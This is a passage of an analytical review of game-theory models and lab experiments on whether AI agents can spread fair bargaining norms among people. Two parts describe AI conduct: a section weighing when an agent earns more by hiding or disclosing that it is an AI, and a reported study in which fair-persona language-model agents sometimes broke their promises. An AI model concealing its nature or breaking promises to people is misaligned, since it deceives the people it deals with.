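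The resulting fair-minded population may depend on the agent. Where cooperation takes hold, most people help everyone and leave the agent to refuse those who do not help. In the same model without the agent, people who never help take over.

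## Using agents that adjust to each person

A Samaritan proposer offers half the sum to everyone, so a human receiver gains nothing from it by being strict. Song and colleagues therefore tried a Discriminatory agent, an AI proposer that makes the higher offer, h, to receivers it predicts to be strict and the lower offer, l, to everyone else. Strict receivers earn more from these agents than lenient receivers do, which gives lenient receivers a reason to copy strict ones.

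The rule doesn't require any concern for fairness, because a proposer that cared only about money would follow it too if it knew what each receiver would accept. It would keep 0.9 when it met a lenient receiver, and settle for 0.5 when asking for more would leave it with nothing. Nowak and colleagues had already found that a population becomes fair when all proposers have this knowledge, whereas in Song's version only the agents have it.

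### When strictness pays

Suppose M Discriminatory agents join N human proposers, k_P of whom make fair offers. A strict receiver gets h from the fair people and from every agent, and nothing from anyone else. A lenient receiver gets h from the fair people and l from everyone else, agents included. On average the strict receiver earns more by

[(h − l) × M − l × (N − k_P)] / (N + M).

The first term is the extra money that agents give strict people, and the second is what strict people lose by rejecting low offers from other people. Strictness pays when

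M > l × (N − k_P) / (h − l).

If all 100 human proposers make low offers, with h = 0.5 and l = 0.1, strict receivers earn more than lenient ones once there are more than 25 agents. With exactly 25, a strict receiver gets 0.5 from one proposer in five and a lenient receiver gets 0.1 from all of them, so both average 0.1. The number of agents needed falls by one for every four human proposers who switch to fair offers. When all of them are fair, a single agent is enough, although strict receivers then average only 0.004 more. Since most real proposers offer 40% or more, an ordinary group might need far fewer than 25 agents.

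The agents affect human proposers later than they affect receivers. They don't change what proposers earn, and whether their example encourages fair offers depends on the receivers. Song and colleagues assume that people see an agent as a fair proposer with a probability equal to the share of strict receivers. Among lenient receivers, every agent makes low offers, which people can copy. With one agent and β = 0.1, low offers take over a group of fair proposers facing lenient receivers with probability 0.30, compared with 0.04 without an agent. Once receivers are strict, the same agent offers half to everyone, so copying it favours fair offers.

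### Eight agents or thirteen

Song and colleagues report that about 8 Discriminatory agents are enough to make the population fair at β = 100. Re-solving their equations in logarithms gives 13. (The other counts and probabilities below are also recalculated unless a source is named.)

At this β, the population leaves LL when receivers turn strict despite low offers, and it leaves HH when receivers turn lenient despite fair ones. Turning strict in LL costs receivers (10 − 0.4M)/(100 + M), and turning lenient in HH costs them 0.4M/(100 + M). The second cost is larger when M is above 12.5, which makes HH harder to leave than LL. With 12 agents, LL's long-run share is about 10¹⁵ times that of HH, and with 13 the ratio is reversed. A numerical overflow like the one that may explain the paper's figure of 58 AI receivers would move the calculated switch to 7 agents.

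Since β multiplies both costs equally, HH also overtakes LL at 13 agents at the three lower values of β, but its lead is small when selection is weak. With 13 agents, the share of time spent in HH is 50% at β = 0.1, 57% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 10. At β = 0.1, even 100 agents raise that share to only 86%, while a single strict AI receiver raises it to almost 98%. Discriminatory agents are therefore a poor choice under weak selection, when people hardly respond to the extra money. Under strong selection, far fewer discriminatory agents than AI receivers are needed.

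The long-run count is again a poor guide to what would happen in a real group that starts out unfair. With 13 agents at β = 100, a strict newcomer in LL still earns less than everyone else and takes over with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸³. The probability is 0.27 with 26 agents and 0.79 with 30. So 26 is the more useful number, and it is well below the 80 AI receivers needed for the same purpose. But Discriminatory agents are proposers, so human receivers have nobody strict to copy until one of them tries being strict.

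The paper also misdescribes how the agents work under weak selection. It says that one agent at β = 0.1 raises the probability of moving from HL to HH to 0.3. The equations give 0.01 for that move, about the same as without an agent, and 0.315 for the move from LH to HH. At this β, the agent mainly helps by setting a fair example for proposers who already face strict receivers.

### Why 50% and 88% are not comparable

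Song and colleagues varied the payoffs, the selection strength and the number of Discriminatory agents, and found that HH had a share of nearly 1 in about 50% of combinations. The figure for Samaritan agents was 88%, and the researchers treat the difference as a loss of robustness.

The Discriminatory grid varied only the number of AI proposers, while the Samaritan grid also varied the number of AI receivers, so nearly all Samaritan combinations included some. Those strict receivers produced most of the fairness. In the Samaritan combinations without AI receivers, HH had an average share of only about 0.3, which is the fairer comparison for agents that only make offers. A quarter of the combinations behind the 50% figure have β = 0.1, where no setting in the grid can lift HH above 91%.

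A larger fair offer, h, makes fairness less common with Samaritan agents, because proposers give up more, but more common with Discriminatory agents, because strict receivers get a larger reward. The number of Discriminatory agents needed before strictness becomes advantageous in LL falls from 33 when h is 0.4 to 20 when h is 0.6. A higher l means more agents are needed. With h at 0.5, raising l from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the number from 25 to 150.

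### Wrong guesses and unfair treatment

Song and colleagues assume that the agents always know what a receiver will do. They suggest that real systems could predict this from past behaviour, emotions, personality or reputation scores, and leave the effect of wrong predictions to future research.

Suppose an agent classifies each receiver correctly with probability a, whether strict or lenient. It sometimes makes a low offer to a strict person, who rejects it, and sometimes offers half to a lenient person. When all human offers are low, strict people earn more than lenient ones once the number of agents exceeds 10/(0.9a − 0.5).

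| Correct predictions | Agents per 100 human proposers at which strictness breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25 |
| 90% | 32 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 70% | 77 |
| 60% | 250 |

Below about 56% accuracy, the agents reward leniency, and adding more of them makes this worse. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so agents that do only slightly better than chance can cause harm. People might also learn to fool the agents. Someone who looked strict to the agents but accepted low offers from people would earn more than either honest type, and no strict norm would develop.

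The effect of errors may depend on the norm people use to judge each other. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, studied agents that help only people with a good reputation in the donation game. Under two of the four norms they tried, cooperation held up until the agents and people made very many mistakes about reputations, then fell sharply. Under the other two, even error rates of around 1% had noticeable effects.

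The other drawback is that discriminatory agents treat lenient people unfairly, offering them a tenth of the sum because they will take it. Song and colleagues describe this as a sanction. Everyone in LL is lenient, so adding 26 agents to an unfair group at first adds 26 more proposers who make low offers. The unfair treatment ends only if the receivers change. In the model they lose only a little money while they learn, but a real person may accept a low wage or a bad settlement because they can't afford to refuse it. An agent that pays such people less would punish them for being poor. Pires and Santos raise a related concern about letting autonomous systems decide which conduct is acceptable.

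### Agents that match each person's demand

A Discriminatory agent has only two offers to choose from. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, let people offer and demand any share up to half, and have everyone play both roles. Their agents adjust to people in both roles too. As a proposer, the agent estimates the least a person will accept and offers that amount, so anyone who demands more gets more. As a receiver, it accepts an offer p with probability

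f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (p − p_c))).

The agent accepts half of all offers at p_c, and θ sets how steeply its acceptance rate rises around that point. A very large θ makes it a fixed, strict receiver that rejects any offer below p_c.

As before, people copy others who earn more and occasionally change their own offer or demand slightly. Cimpeanu and Stewart find three outcomes. In the fair one, people's offers and demands settle at the same level, which is set by the agents. In the unfair one, people offer nothing and accept anything. In the third, which they call "unintended consequences", people make reasonable offers that the agents accept but demand so much that they reject one another's offers. In simulations with 100 people who met agents in 10% of their interactions, each outcome followed from a substantial range of starting points.

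#### What the fair outcome requires

Imagine that everyone offers and demands the same share. Anyone who offers less will have the offer refused by other people, and anyone who demands more will have to refuse theirs. Demanding less means getting less from the agents. The remaining option is to offer slightly more, which costs money with people but makes the agents more likely to accept. If that pays, offers rise, and demands can then rise after them. It pays when

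γ × [(1 − p) × f′(p) − f(p)] > 1 − γ,

where γ is the share of a person's interactions that involve agents and f′(p) is how fast acceptance rises with the offer.

When γ = 0.1 and p_c = 0.25, an offer of 0.25 gives f = 0.5 and f′ = θ/4, so the condition becomes 0.1875θ > 9.5, or θ above about 51. The requirement falls to 50.5 for offers just under 0.25. An agent with this slope accepts 7% of offers of 0.20 and 93% of offers of 0.30, so it behaves almost like one with a fixed minimum. Agents have to be closer to a fixed rule when they are rarer. The slope has to exceed about 24 if they take part in 20% of interactions and about 104 if they take part in 5%.

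People who copy each other under this rule end up offering about a quarter of the sum, so calling the result "fair" overstates it. For them to offer half, p_c has to be near 0.5, and the slope then has to exceed about 76 at γ = 0.1.

#### Getting out of the other two outcomes

A steep rule helps to keep a fair population fair but does little for one that offers nothing. If people raise their offers from zero by a tiny amount, an agent with a slope of 50 still refuses practically all of them. Cimpeanu and Stewart show that small steps can break the unfair outcome only if

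γ > 1 / (f′(0) − f(0) + 1).

When p_c is 0.25, the best slope for this purpose is about 7, and even then agents must take part in more than 58% of interactions. That slope is far too gentle to support fairness when agents are in the minority.

People who can change their offers in one jump face an easier problem. Suppose the agents' rule is so steep that it is practically a fixed minimum of 0.25. A proposer who jumps from 0 to just above 0.25 then gains almost 0.75 with an agent and loses about 0.25 with a person, so the jump raises the proposer's average payoff once agents take part in more than about a quarter of interactions. This is the break-even share from Song's model with a low offer of 0 and a high offer of 0.25.

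The third outcome depends even more on people changing their strategies in small steps. With p_c at 0.25 and a slope near 50, people in this state offer about 0.32 and demand 0.5. Someone who lowers their demand slightly still can't accept other people's offers, and gets a little less from the agents. But someone who lowered it to 0.32 in one step would gain 0.288 from other people, averaged over all their games as receiver, and lose only 0.018 from agents. Real bargainers often make jumps of this size, so this outcome seems less of a danger in practice than in the simulations. It also disappears in the simulations when p_c is 0.5. The best offer to make to agents is then half, which is also the most that people can demand, so people accept one another's offers.

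### When disclosure pays

These three outcomes assume that people don't know which players are agents. Cimpeanu and Stewart then ask when an agent earns more by telling people that it is an agent. People might offer a known agent more or less than they offer a person, and demand more or less from it. Telling them might also help the agent estimate their demands more accurately.

An agent's average earnings change linearly with the probability that it discloses being an agent, so it does best by either always disclosing or never disclosing. Disclosure clearly raises its earnings if people offer known agents more, demand less from them and become easier to predict. If some of these reactions raise earnings and others lower them, the better policy can depend on the agent's accuracy. In some cases only an accurate agent gains by disclosing, and in others only an inaccurate one does, so improving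 the technology could change which policy earns more.

According to the paper's text, disclosure always earns the agent more money when people both offer more and demand more. That can't be right in general, because a higher demand costs the agent money. The printed derivation reverses the sign of the change in demand, which probably explains the mistake.

Cimpeanu and Stewart also consider a repeated donation game in which a person stays only if they get a large enough share of the total benefit. When the recipient gains 1.5 times what the helper gives up and the person wants 40% of the total, only about 0.01% of randomly chosen strategies for the agent satisfy the person. Disclosure usually makes such strategies even rarer, unless it leads people to accept less or to get more out of cooperation.

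None of this shows whether agents that people know are AI would make people fairer. An agent can earn more when people know it is an AI but have less influence on how they treat each other.

### Discriminating agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The names Samaritan and Discriminatory come from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger one. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared Samaritan agents, which help everyone, with Discriminatory agents, which help only cooperative people. Samaritan agents produced more cooperation when selection was weak, and Discriminatory agents did so only when selection was strong.

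A calculation with 100 people and the copying rule above shows where the difference comes from. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The table gives the number of agents needed to make cooperation more likely to take over than defection.

| β | Agents that help everyone | Agents that help only cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 102 |
| 1 | 58 | 102 |
| 10 | more than 800,000 | 102 |

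When agents help everyone, cooperators earn less than defectors, so the agents can spread cooperation only by giving people an example to copy. This works when people give little weight to earnings. Discriminating agents treat each person as that person treats others, so they don't set a consistent example, but once there are 102 of them, cooperation earns more than defection. Stronger selection makes people respond more to that advantage but doesn't change the number of agents needed to create it.

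If people don't copy the agents at all, unconditional help loses its one advantage. Fu and colleagues give a formula for very weak selection on a network where each player has k neighbours. When cooperation doesn't already prevail by itself, agents that respond in kind raise it above half once their share of the places exceeds

((c/b) × k − 1) / (k − 1),

with c the cost of helping and b the benefit. For four neighbours and a benefit of twice the cost, that is a third. Neutral agents would need two thirds. Putting agents that help everyone into the same formula gives no solution, so no number of them would be enough.

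Research on reputation supports the same conclusion. Pires and Santos found that when the benefit of help was twice its cost, agents that helped only people in good standing brought about nearly full cooperation under two norms while making up about 5% of the population. Agents that helped everyone left cooperation among people largely unchanged. When people couldn't copy the agents, the selective agents had a weaker effect, but the pattern stayed the same.

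The comparison with the Ultimatum Game is limited because the agents reward different behavior. A discriminating agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma rewards people for being good to others, whereas one in the Ultimatum Game rewards them for insisting on a good share for themselves. Other people benefit only if enough receivers insist on a good share and proposers respond with better offers. Someone who makes generous offers but accepts poor ones gets a tenth of the sum from a Discriminatory agent.

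Zimmaro and colleagues also found that, when people can tell agents from humans, cooperation increases if they ignore the agents' earnings. In the Ultimatum Game, this would help strict AI receivers most under strong selection. At β = 100, lenient people in LL almost never copy a strict agent, because it earns 0.1 less than they do. If they ignored its earnings and copied it half the time, 43 strict agents would be enough to make fair offers pay, compared with 80 under the original rule.

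## Testing the prediction: people who met programmed players

Every count of agents so far assumes that people copy whoever earns more. *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment* (Winter and Zamir, 2005) came closest to testing this idea on real people. Participants played the Ultimatum Game with one another and with computer programs that had fixed strategies. Some programs played the equal split, while others played closer to the selfish equilibrium, in which the proposer keeps far more than the receiver gets.

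The paper's abstract reports that people behaved significantly differently depending on which kind of program was present. Winter and Zamir call the programs "mutants" and take the result as support for an evolutionary explanation of how people play. The result supports the general claim that fixed players can change how people bargain, but the abstract doesn't give the group sizes, the proportion of programs or the size of the effect, so it has no figures to compare with the models' counts. It also doesn't mention what participants knew about the programs.

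It also compares fair programs with selfish ones. A difference between the two conditions could arise because fair programs made people fairer, selfish programs made them less fair, or both. It could also arise without anyone copying the programs, since a proposer who keeps meeting programs that accept small offers can learn from those results alone to make more small offers.

### How proposers react to rejection

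Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999), in *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game*, studied this kind of learning without programmed players. In Jerusalem and Bonn, 192 people played a game in which proposers could offer either 5 or 2 points out of 10. Receivers could reject only the low offer. Each session had eight proposers and eight receivers, who kept their roles for eight rounds and never met the same partner twice. In half of the sessions, proposers saw immediately whether the receiver had accepted. In the other half, they learned only their total earnings, at the end.

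With these payoffs the break-even share is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 37.5%. The next table gives the paper's figures for each of the six sessions that had immediate feedback, along with earnings calculated from those figures.

| Low offers rejected | Low offer earned proposers | Share of offers that were equal | Receivers earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 22% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 22% | 2.3 |
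| 40% | 4.8 | 22% | 2.0 |
| 43% | 4.5 | 28% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 44% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 77% | 3.9 |

Equal offers stayed at 22% until the rejection rate was above break-even, and then rose steeply. The models predict this for proposers, although there were only six sessions and the experimenters did not control how tough each group was. Abbink and colleagues also found that the sessions with the most frequent early rejections had the largest increase in equal offers from the first half to the second, which makes it more likely that the rejections caused the change. But proposers reacted slowly. In the session with 50% rejections, more than half of all offers were still low, even though a low offer earned a point less than an equal one.

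Receivers did worst when they rejected about 40% of low offers, because they lost money on the rejections without getting many better offers. A few strict AI receivers could likewise destroy money without improving offers much if they bring a group only as far as the break-even point.

Proposers in this experiment reacted to what had just happened to them. They were not copying success, because they couldn't see what other proposers earned. After a rejection, they switched to an equal offer 44% of the time, compared with 11% after an accepted low offer. The change often didn't last, since proposers followed 46% of their equal offers with a low one in the next round.

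These rates allow a rough estimate of β, the selection intensity. Suppose proposers who have just made a low offer reconsider it with a fixed probability, and those who reconsider use Song's copying formula to compare what the low offer earned (0.8 if accepted, 0 if rejected) with the 0.5 an equal offer would have earned. Both switching rates fit if proposers reconsider about half the time and β is about 4. In Song's game, with a low offer of 0.1, about 18 strict AI receivers per 100 people would then be enough for copying to favor fair offers.

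That estimate is fragile. The same rule predicts that proposers would return to low offers only about a quarter of the time, not 46%. The count of 18 also depends on how strongly receivers respond to money, but the estimate of that response comes from proposers.

Receivers in the experiment didn't seem to respond to money in the way the models assume. They rejected 41% of low offers when proposers could see the rejection and 23% when they couldn't (averages across sessions, with p = 0.051 for the difference). The rate fell from 40% in the first four rounds to 29% in the last four when rejections were visible, but barely changed, from 24% to 21%, when they were hidden. If receivers had simply been learning that rejection costs money, the rate should have fallen in both cases.

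Abbink and colleagues conclude that people reject low offers partly out of resentment and partly to teach proposers a lesson, which is less worthwhile as the end of the game approaches. Teaching proposers benefits all receivers, but only the receiver who rejects an offer loses money by doing so. Song's receivers have neither motive. If AI agents did some of the teaching, people might put more effort into it because it was working, or they might leave it to the agents. We can't tell from this experiment which would happen.

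The proposers who got no feedback made equal offers more often from the beginning, 71% of the time in the first round compared with 50% for those who got feedback. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers with feedback were testing how much receivers would tolerate, while those who couldn't test played safe. Expecting receivers to be strict can therefore support fair offers before anyone has rejected one. Telling proposers that strict agents are present might work faster than letting them find out.

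### What people are used to receiving

In Song's model, AI proposers reduce what human receivers lose by being strict, but give them no reason to want more. Real receivers may come to want more simply because they have been getting more.

*What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) tested this with 150 people in Zurich. For the first 15 rounds, some participants played in a market where two proposers competed for one receiver, and the rest in a market where two receivers competed for one proposer. Competition pushed the average offer to 78 chips out of 100 in the first market and 31 in the second. Everyone then played 15 rounds of the ordinary one-to-one game with changing partners. Before seeing the proposer's offer, receivers had to state the smallest offer they would accept.

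In the first of these rounds, receivers used to low offers demanded 36 chips on average, and those used to high offers demanded 49. Neither group had yet seen an offer in the new game, so the difference must have come from their experience in the market. A chip was worth three times as much to a proposer as to a receiver, so these demands were about 16% and 24% of the money the pair would share.

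The gap shrank by about 0.44 chips a round, or by roughly half over 15 rounds. It averaged 10 chips over the whole period, although that average is significant only at the 10% level. The effect of the market experience therefore continued after the market ended, but the experiment was over within about 75 minutes, so we can't tell whether any effect remained the next day.

People may demand more because their idea of a fair share has changed, or because they now mind unfairness more. Herz and Taubinsky's data could be explained by a change in the idea of a fair share alone, from about 40% to about 60% of the total, or by a change in sensitivity to unfairness alone, which would have roughly doubled.

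Herz and Taubinsky then ran two more experiments to find out which part of the experience mattered. In one, participants swapped roles between the two phases. In the other, participants also saw the average offers and acceptance rates in both markets. They estimate that 50–75% of the effect came from observing offers and the rest from participants' own earnings. So AI proposers might raise the demands of receivers who never meet them, if those receivers hear what the agents offer.

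This gives AI proposers an influence that Song's model leaves out, but probably a small one. In Zurich, a difference of 47 chips in past offers changed demands by 13 chips. If one proposer in five began to offer 50% instead of 40%, the average offer would rise by two percentage points and, at the same ratio, the lowest acceptable offer would rise by about half a point. The effect could also work against fairness, because discriminatory agents make low offers to lenient people, who may get used to them and become even more willing to accept.

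Sometimes a description of other players, without prior experience of them, is enough to change how people respond to offers. Giorgetta, Grecucci and colleagues (2021), in *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, told 38 students that they would play with two groups of people. One group usually offered 4 or 5 euros out of 10, and the other usually offered 1 or 2. The students then received the same 20 offers from each group. They rejected more of the unfair offers from the group they expected to be fair.

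An earlier experiment by one of the team had found the same effect by giving separate groups different expectations. In the newer study, the same person applied different standards to different partners within an hour. That looks more like a reaction to a particular group's reputation than a lasting change in what the person considers fair. People might therefore become strict with AI agents known for fair offers and still accept poor offers from everyone else. Every student also received 10 euros whatever they chose, although they didn't know this while playing.

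After the bargaining, the students divided money among the same partners, who this time couldn't refuse. They gave more to partners from the group with a reputation for fairness, and more to those who had made equal offers, especially if they had expected those partners to be unfair.

Harrison and McCabe (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Simple Bargaining Experiment*, tested whether people in the Ultimatum Game depart from the selfish prediction because they care about fairness or because they don't know how others think and what motivates them. Their results favoured the second explanation.

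If demands follow expectations, both fair and unfair norms are more stable than in Song's model. People used to fair offers would have a reason to stay strict, instead of drifting towards leniency as Song's receivers do. In a group where low offers are normal, receivers would expect little and reject fewer offers, so it would be harder for agents to start a change.

### Whether a norm outlasts the programs

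Programmed players can change how a group starts out playing without changing how it ends up playing. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) reports the experiment on learned ideas of fairness that Gale and colleagues cite. Two players claimed shares at the same time, and both got nothing if their claims could not both be met. Players alternated between the two roles and earned lottery tickets for a $10 prize.

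Sixteen groups of 12 people each began with ten practice games against programmed partners, which gradually moved their claims towards one of four target outcomes. One of these targets gave both players the same amount. The practice was enough to bring a group close to any of the four targets by the time its members began to play each other, which they did for 40 games without the programs.

By the end, groups had moved away from two of the targets, including the equal one. Neither was an equilibrium, so a player could earn slightly more by making a different claim, and participants exploited differences of about a tenth of a cent. Their ideas of what was fair had changed along with their claims. The review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* cites this experiment as evidence that an induced equilibrium can have lasting effects. The results fit that claim as long as the programs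 lead people to an outcome that is an equilibrium without them.

In the Ultimatum Game, fair offers meet this condition if enough human receivers are strict. With Song's payoffs and 50 strict agents added to 100 human receivers, fair offers earn more than unfair ones once 17 of the people are strict. After the agents are removed, 45 of the people must be strict for fair offers to keep earning more. A trial that ended as soon as offers became fair could therefore mistake a temporary effect of the agents for a new norm.

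The experiment also suggests that people can respond very strongly to money, with a β closer to Song's higher values than to 0.1. But a screen showed participants their potential partners' latest claims and, in most groups, which claim would earn the most against those claims. People who see less of what others are claiming may learn much more slowly. In Benndorf's experiment, participants knowingly played an ultimatum game against computers that copied the behaviour of earlier participants. They had no human partner to be fair to, yet their play was still far from the selfish prediction towards the end of the experiment. The paper's likely explanations are incomplete learning and uncertainty about what the other side would do.

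### Learning to be strict from someone else

In the models, human receivers become strict almost entirely by copying others. If people don't learn strictness this way, nearly all of it has to come from the agents.

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports an experiment on this with 200 people. Participants first accepted or rejected offers made to them, which ranged from 10% to 90% of the sum. They then decided on behalf of another receiver, called the Teacher, and learned after each decision whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again.

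For half the participants, the Teacher tended to reject offers that gave the receiver too little. For the other half, the Teacher also tended to reject offers that gave the receiver too much, which few people do. The researchers chose this preference as a hard test, because anyone who adopts it has to give up most of the money.

People adopted it to some extent. Their rejection rate rose by about 10 percentage points more for a 70% share, and about 15 more for a 90% share, than that of people whose Teacher rejected only low offers. They also rated such offers about one point less fair on a scale with a midpoint of 4. In the best-fitting computer model, participants worked out what the Teacher cared about rather than memorising a response to each offer.

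Rejections of low offers rose in both halves of the experiment. Song's agents need to spread this kind of strictness, but both Teachers rejected low offers, so there was no comparison group. Some of the rise may have come from practice or from seeing many unfair offers in a row. An earlier study by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2018) provides better evidence. It found that people became more willing to reject low offers made to them after learning that someone else wanted to punish such offers.

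The journal's editors rated the newer study's evidence "incomplete". Their main concern was that people may feel less guilty about generous offers as an experiment goes on, and that seeing someone else accept such offers may reduce the guilt further. If so, the difference between the two halves would show that a selfish example weakens fairness, not that an egalitarian example teaches it. This would still matter for AI agents, since a lenient agent could make people less strict.

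The learning in these studies differs from the copying in Song's model because the Teacher didn't earn more than the participants. People picked up a costly preference without any sign that it would earn them more. If real receivers are as little influenced by what a strict agent earns, fewer agents could be needed than in Song's model under strong selection.

But the teaching was also far more direct than most bargainers get. Participants made repeated decisions for a single Teacher, who corrected them each time, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards. Someone negotiating a salary or a price rarely sees other people's rejections, so strict agents that refuse bad offers in private may not teach anyone.

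### What people learn from seeing the whole group

Showing players information about their group might make up for this. Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013), in *Learning (not) to yield*, compared people who saw only their own results with people who also saw how others were playing. They divided 128 students into groups of four proposers and four receivers, who kept their roles for 100 rounds but changed partners at random. In each round, the proposer offered part of 10 points while the receiver stated a demand, the lowest offer they would accept. Each then saw the other's number. Half the students also saw the median offer and median demand among the other pairs in their group, and how many of those pairs had reached a deal.

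The extra information made hardly any difference. Proposers offered 4.97 points on average and receivers demanded 4.79, with no significant difference between the two conditions. Both groups moved towards equal sharing and stayed there until a very short phase at the end, when people tolerated less equal splits.

Avrahami and colleagues explain the movement by regret over missed earnings. Suppose a receiver demands 5 points and a proposer offers 1. The proposer could have kept 5 by offering 5, while the receiver could have had only 1 by accepting, so the proposer has more to regret and is more likely to give way. If the offer is 4, the missed earnings are 5 and 4, and the pressure to give way is almost the same for both. They found that regret predicted changes in play well, especially for proposers. Song's model has the same imbalance, but there it comes from players comparing their earnings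 with other people's.

Some people in the study also behaved like fixed agents. Of the 64 proposers, 27 offered an equal split throughout, and 21 of the 64 receivers always demanded one. The remaining players ended up close to equal sharing too, with average offers above 4.9 and average demands of about 4.6 to 4.8. This is consistent with the fixed players influencing the others, but the experimenters didn't assign the fixed players to groups at random, and everyone may have begun with similar views. All the students had taken part in ultimatum experiments before. Strict AI agents would have little left to change in a group where a third of receivers already insist on half.

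None of this directly tests whether people copy high earners, because the group information showed what people offered and demanded but not what they earned. To test it, an experimenter would have to show proposers what other proposers earned and receivers what other receivers earned. This information should help fair offers spread among proposers once enough receivers are strict, but it could also work against fair offers by showing receivers that being strict lowers their earnings.

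## Testing the prediction: whether people respond to machines and copy them

In Song's model, a strict AI agent is equivalent to a strict person, both as a bargaining partner and as an example to copy. Many experiments have examined how people bargain with machines, with conflicting results, but very few have tested whether people copy a machine's behavior when they deal with other people.

### How people respond to a machine's offers

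Sanfey (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people while they responded to splits of $10. Some offers came from a computer and others supposedly from ten people the participants had just met, but both followed a script with identical amounts. Participants accepted every equal split. They rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they believed a person had made them. Low offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that often responds to anger and disgust, and participants with more activity there rejected more of these offers. The article doesn't say who, if anyone, received the computer's share.

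Later studies differ on how much more often people reject offers from humans than from computers. In *Money talks*, 28 people rejected 34% of offers from humans and 18% of offers from computers, averaged over equal splits and offers of a fifth of the total. The 51 participants in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* also rejected more human offers, but the more suitable of its two analyses showed no clear sign that the gap was larger for unfair offers. If people reject even fair offers from humans more often, anger at unfairness can't be the whole explanation. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* found practically no gap, with people accepting 53% of offers from computers and 52% of offers from humans.

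Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, also found no significant difference in two online experiments with about 550 people in total. They suggest that participants felt less anger because they saw only an anonymous silhouette of each human proposer. When people bargain with AI agents online, the people and most of the agents would be similarly faceless.

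### Who loses when a machine is refused

Rejecting a low offer normally punishes whoever made it. A computer has no use for money, so rejecting its offer punishes nobody unless a person receives the computer's share. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* compares a human partner with five kinds of machine partner. In four of them, the machine's earnings go to its programmer, to an uninvolved third person, to the machine itself or to nobody. In the fifth, participants learn nothing about the earnings.

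Two large experiments took opposite approaches. In *Ultimatum Game Behavior in a Social-Preferences Vacuum Chamber*, Benndorf, Große Brinkhaus and von Siemens (2021) made sure that nobody else lost anything and told participants so. The 487 participants took part in nine waves of new people and played ten rounds with changing partners. In the first wave, proposers and receivers played each other. In the second, receivers played computers that repeated the first wave's offers. In the third, proposers played computers that repeated the second wave's demands, and later waves continued this alternation.

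In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played with other participants, and ChatGPT made some of those participants' decisions. The participants still received the money when ChatGPT decided for them. The table compares average offers and lowest acceptable offers, out of 10, in the two experiments.

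| | With a person | With a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable offer, Benndorf and colleagues (nobody behind the machine) | 3.45 | 1.87 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, Dvorak and colleagues (a person behind the machine) | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Offer, Benndorf and colleagues | 4.34 | 4.13 |
| Offer, Dvorak and colleagues | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Receivers lowered their demands by nearly half when the machine played on nobody's behalf, and raised them very slightly when it played on a person's behalf. The experiments also differ in other ways, including who took part and how many rounds they played, but the contrast fits the idea that people reject low offers to punish someone. A company's negotiating software has an owner who profits from each deal, so people would probably be about as strict with it as with a human negotiator. They might be more lenient with an agent that bargains for nobody.

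This matters most for Discriminatory agents. If such an agent based its expectations on how people treat machines, it could mistake someone who is strict with other people for someone lenient, and offer them less.

### How people treat machines as receivers

The proposers in the vacuum-chamber experiment hardly took advantage of the computers' leniency. Their average offer fell by only 0.21, which could be chance, and even in the last wave it stayed well above what selfish players would offer. Song's model predicts that low offers spread when receivers are lenient, but these proposers had only ten rounds to learn how lenient the computers were. They saw only whether each offer succeeded, not how much less would have been enough. Each wave also started again with new participants.

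Benndorf and colleagues found that people's behaviour changed over the ten rounds when they played against computers, but not when they played against each other. Receivers became more lenient, and proposers became less generous, though more slowly. If people focus more on money when they deal with machines, β is higher in those dealings, and a higher β generally means more agents are needed.

Proposers in Dvorak's experiment offered 0.28 less when ChatGPT decided for the receiver. The difference is clearly more than chance, but under 3% of the sum. It may also overestimate the everyday difference, because each proposer said what they would offer in both cases, which encourages people to treat the two differently. When participants didn't know whether ChatGPT or the other person would decide, they behaved much as they did with people, even though many expected others to use ChatGPT.

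*The art of compensation* describes a review of more than 90 experiments, which concluded that people behave more selfishly towards computer players and try to exploit them. It also describes a game in which groups must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups of three people and three AI agents did no better than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more. This would happen if people contributed less because the agents were there. Human receivers might similarly leave it to strict agents to reject low offers.

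An agent's behaviour can reduce this disadvantage. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) gave language-model agents a selfish, cooperative or fair persona and had 1,152 people play social dilemmas in which players could communicate. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as they did with other people, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. Treiman and colleagues cite a study in which people offered more to an AI when it was programmed to maximise its profits than when it acted at random. So proposers might also offer more to an agent if they know it rejects low offers.

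### Teaching an AI to be fair

People can also become stricter when they know their choices will train an AI, even before that AI has done anything. In Treiman's 2023 experiments, participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from people and half from an AI. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI, and a webcam icon and a caption reminded them in every round.

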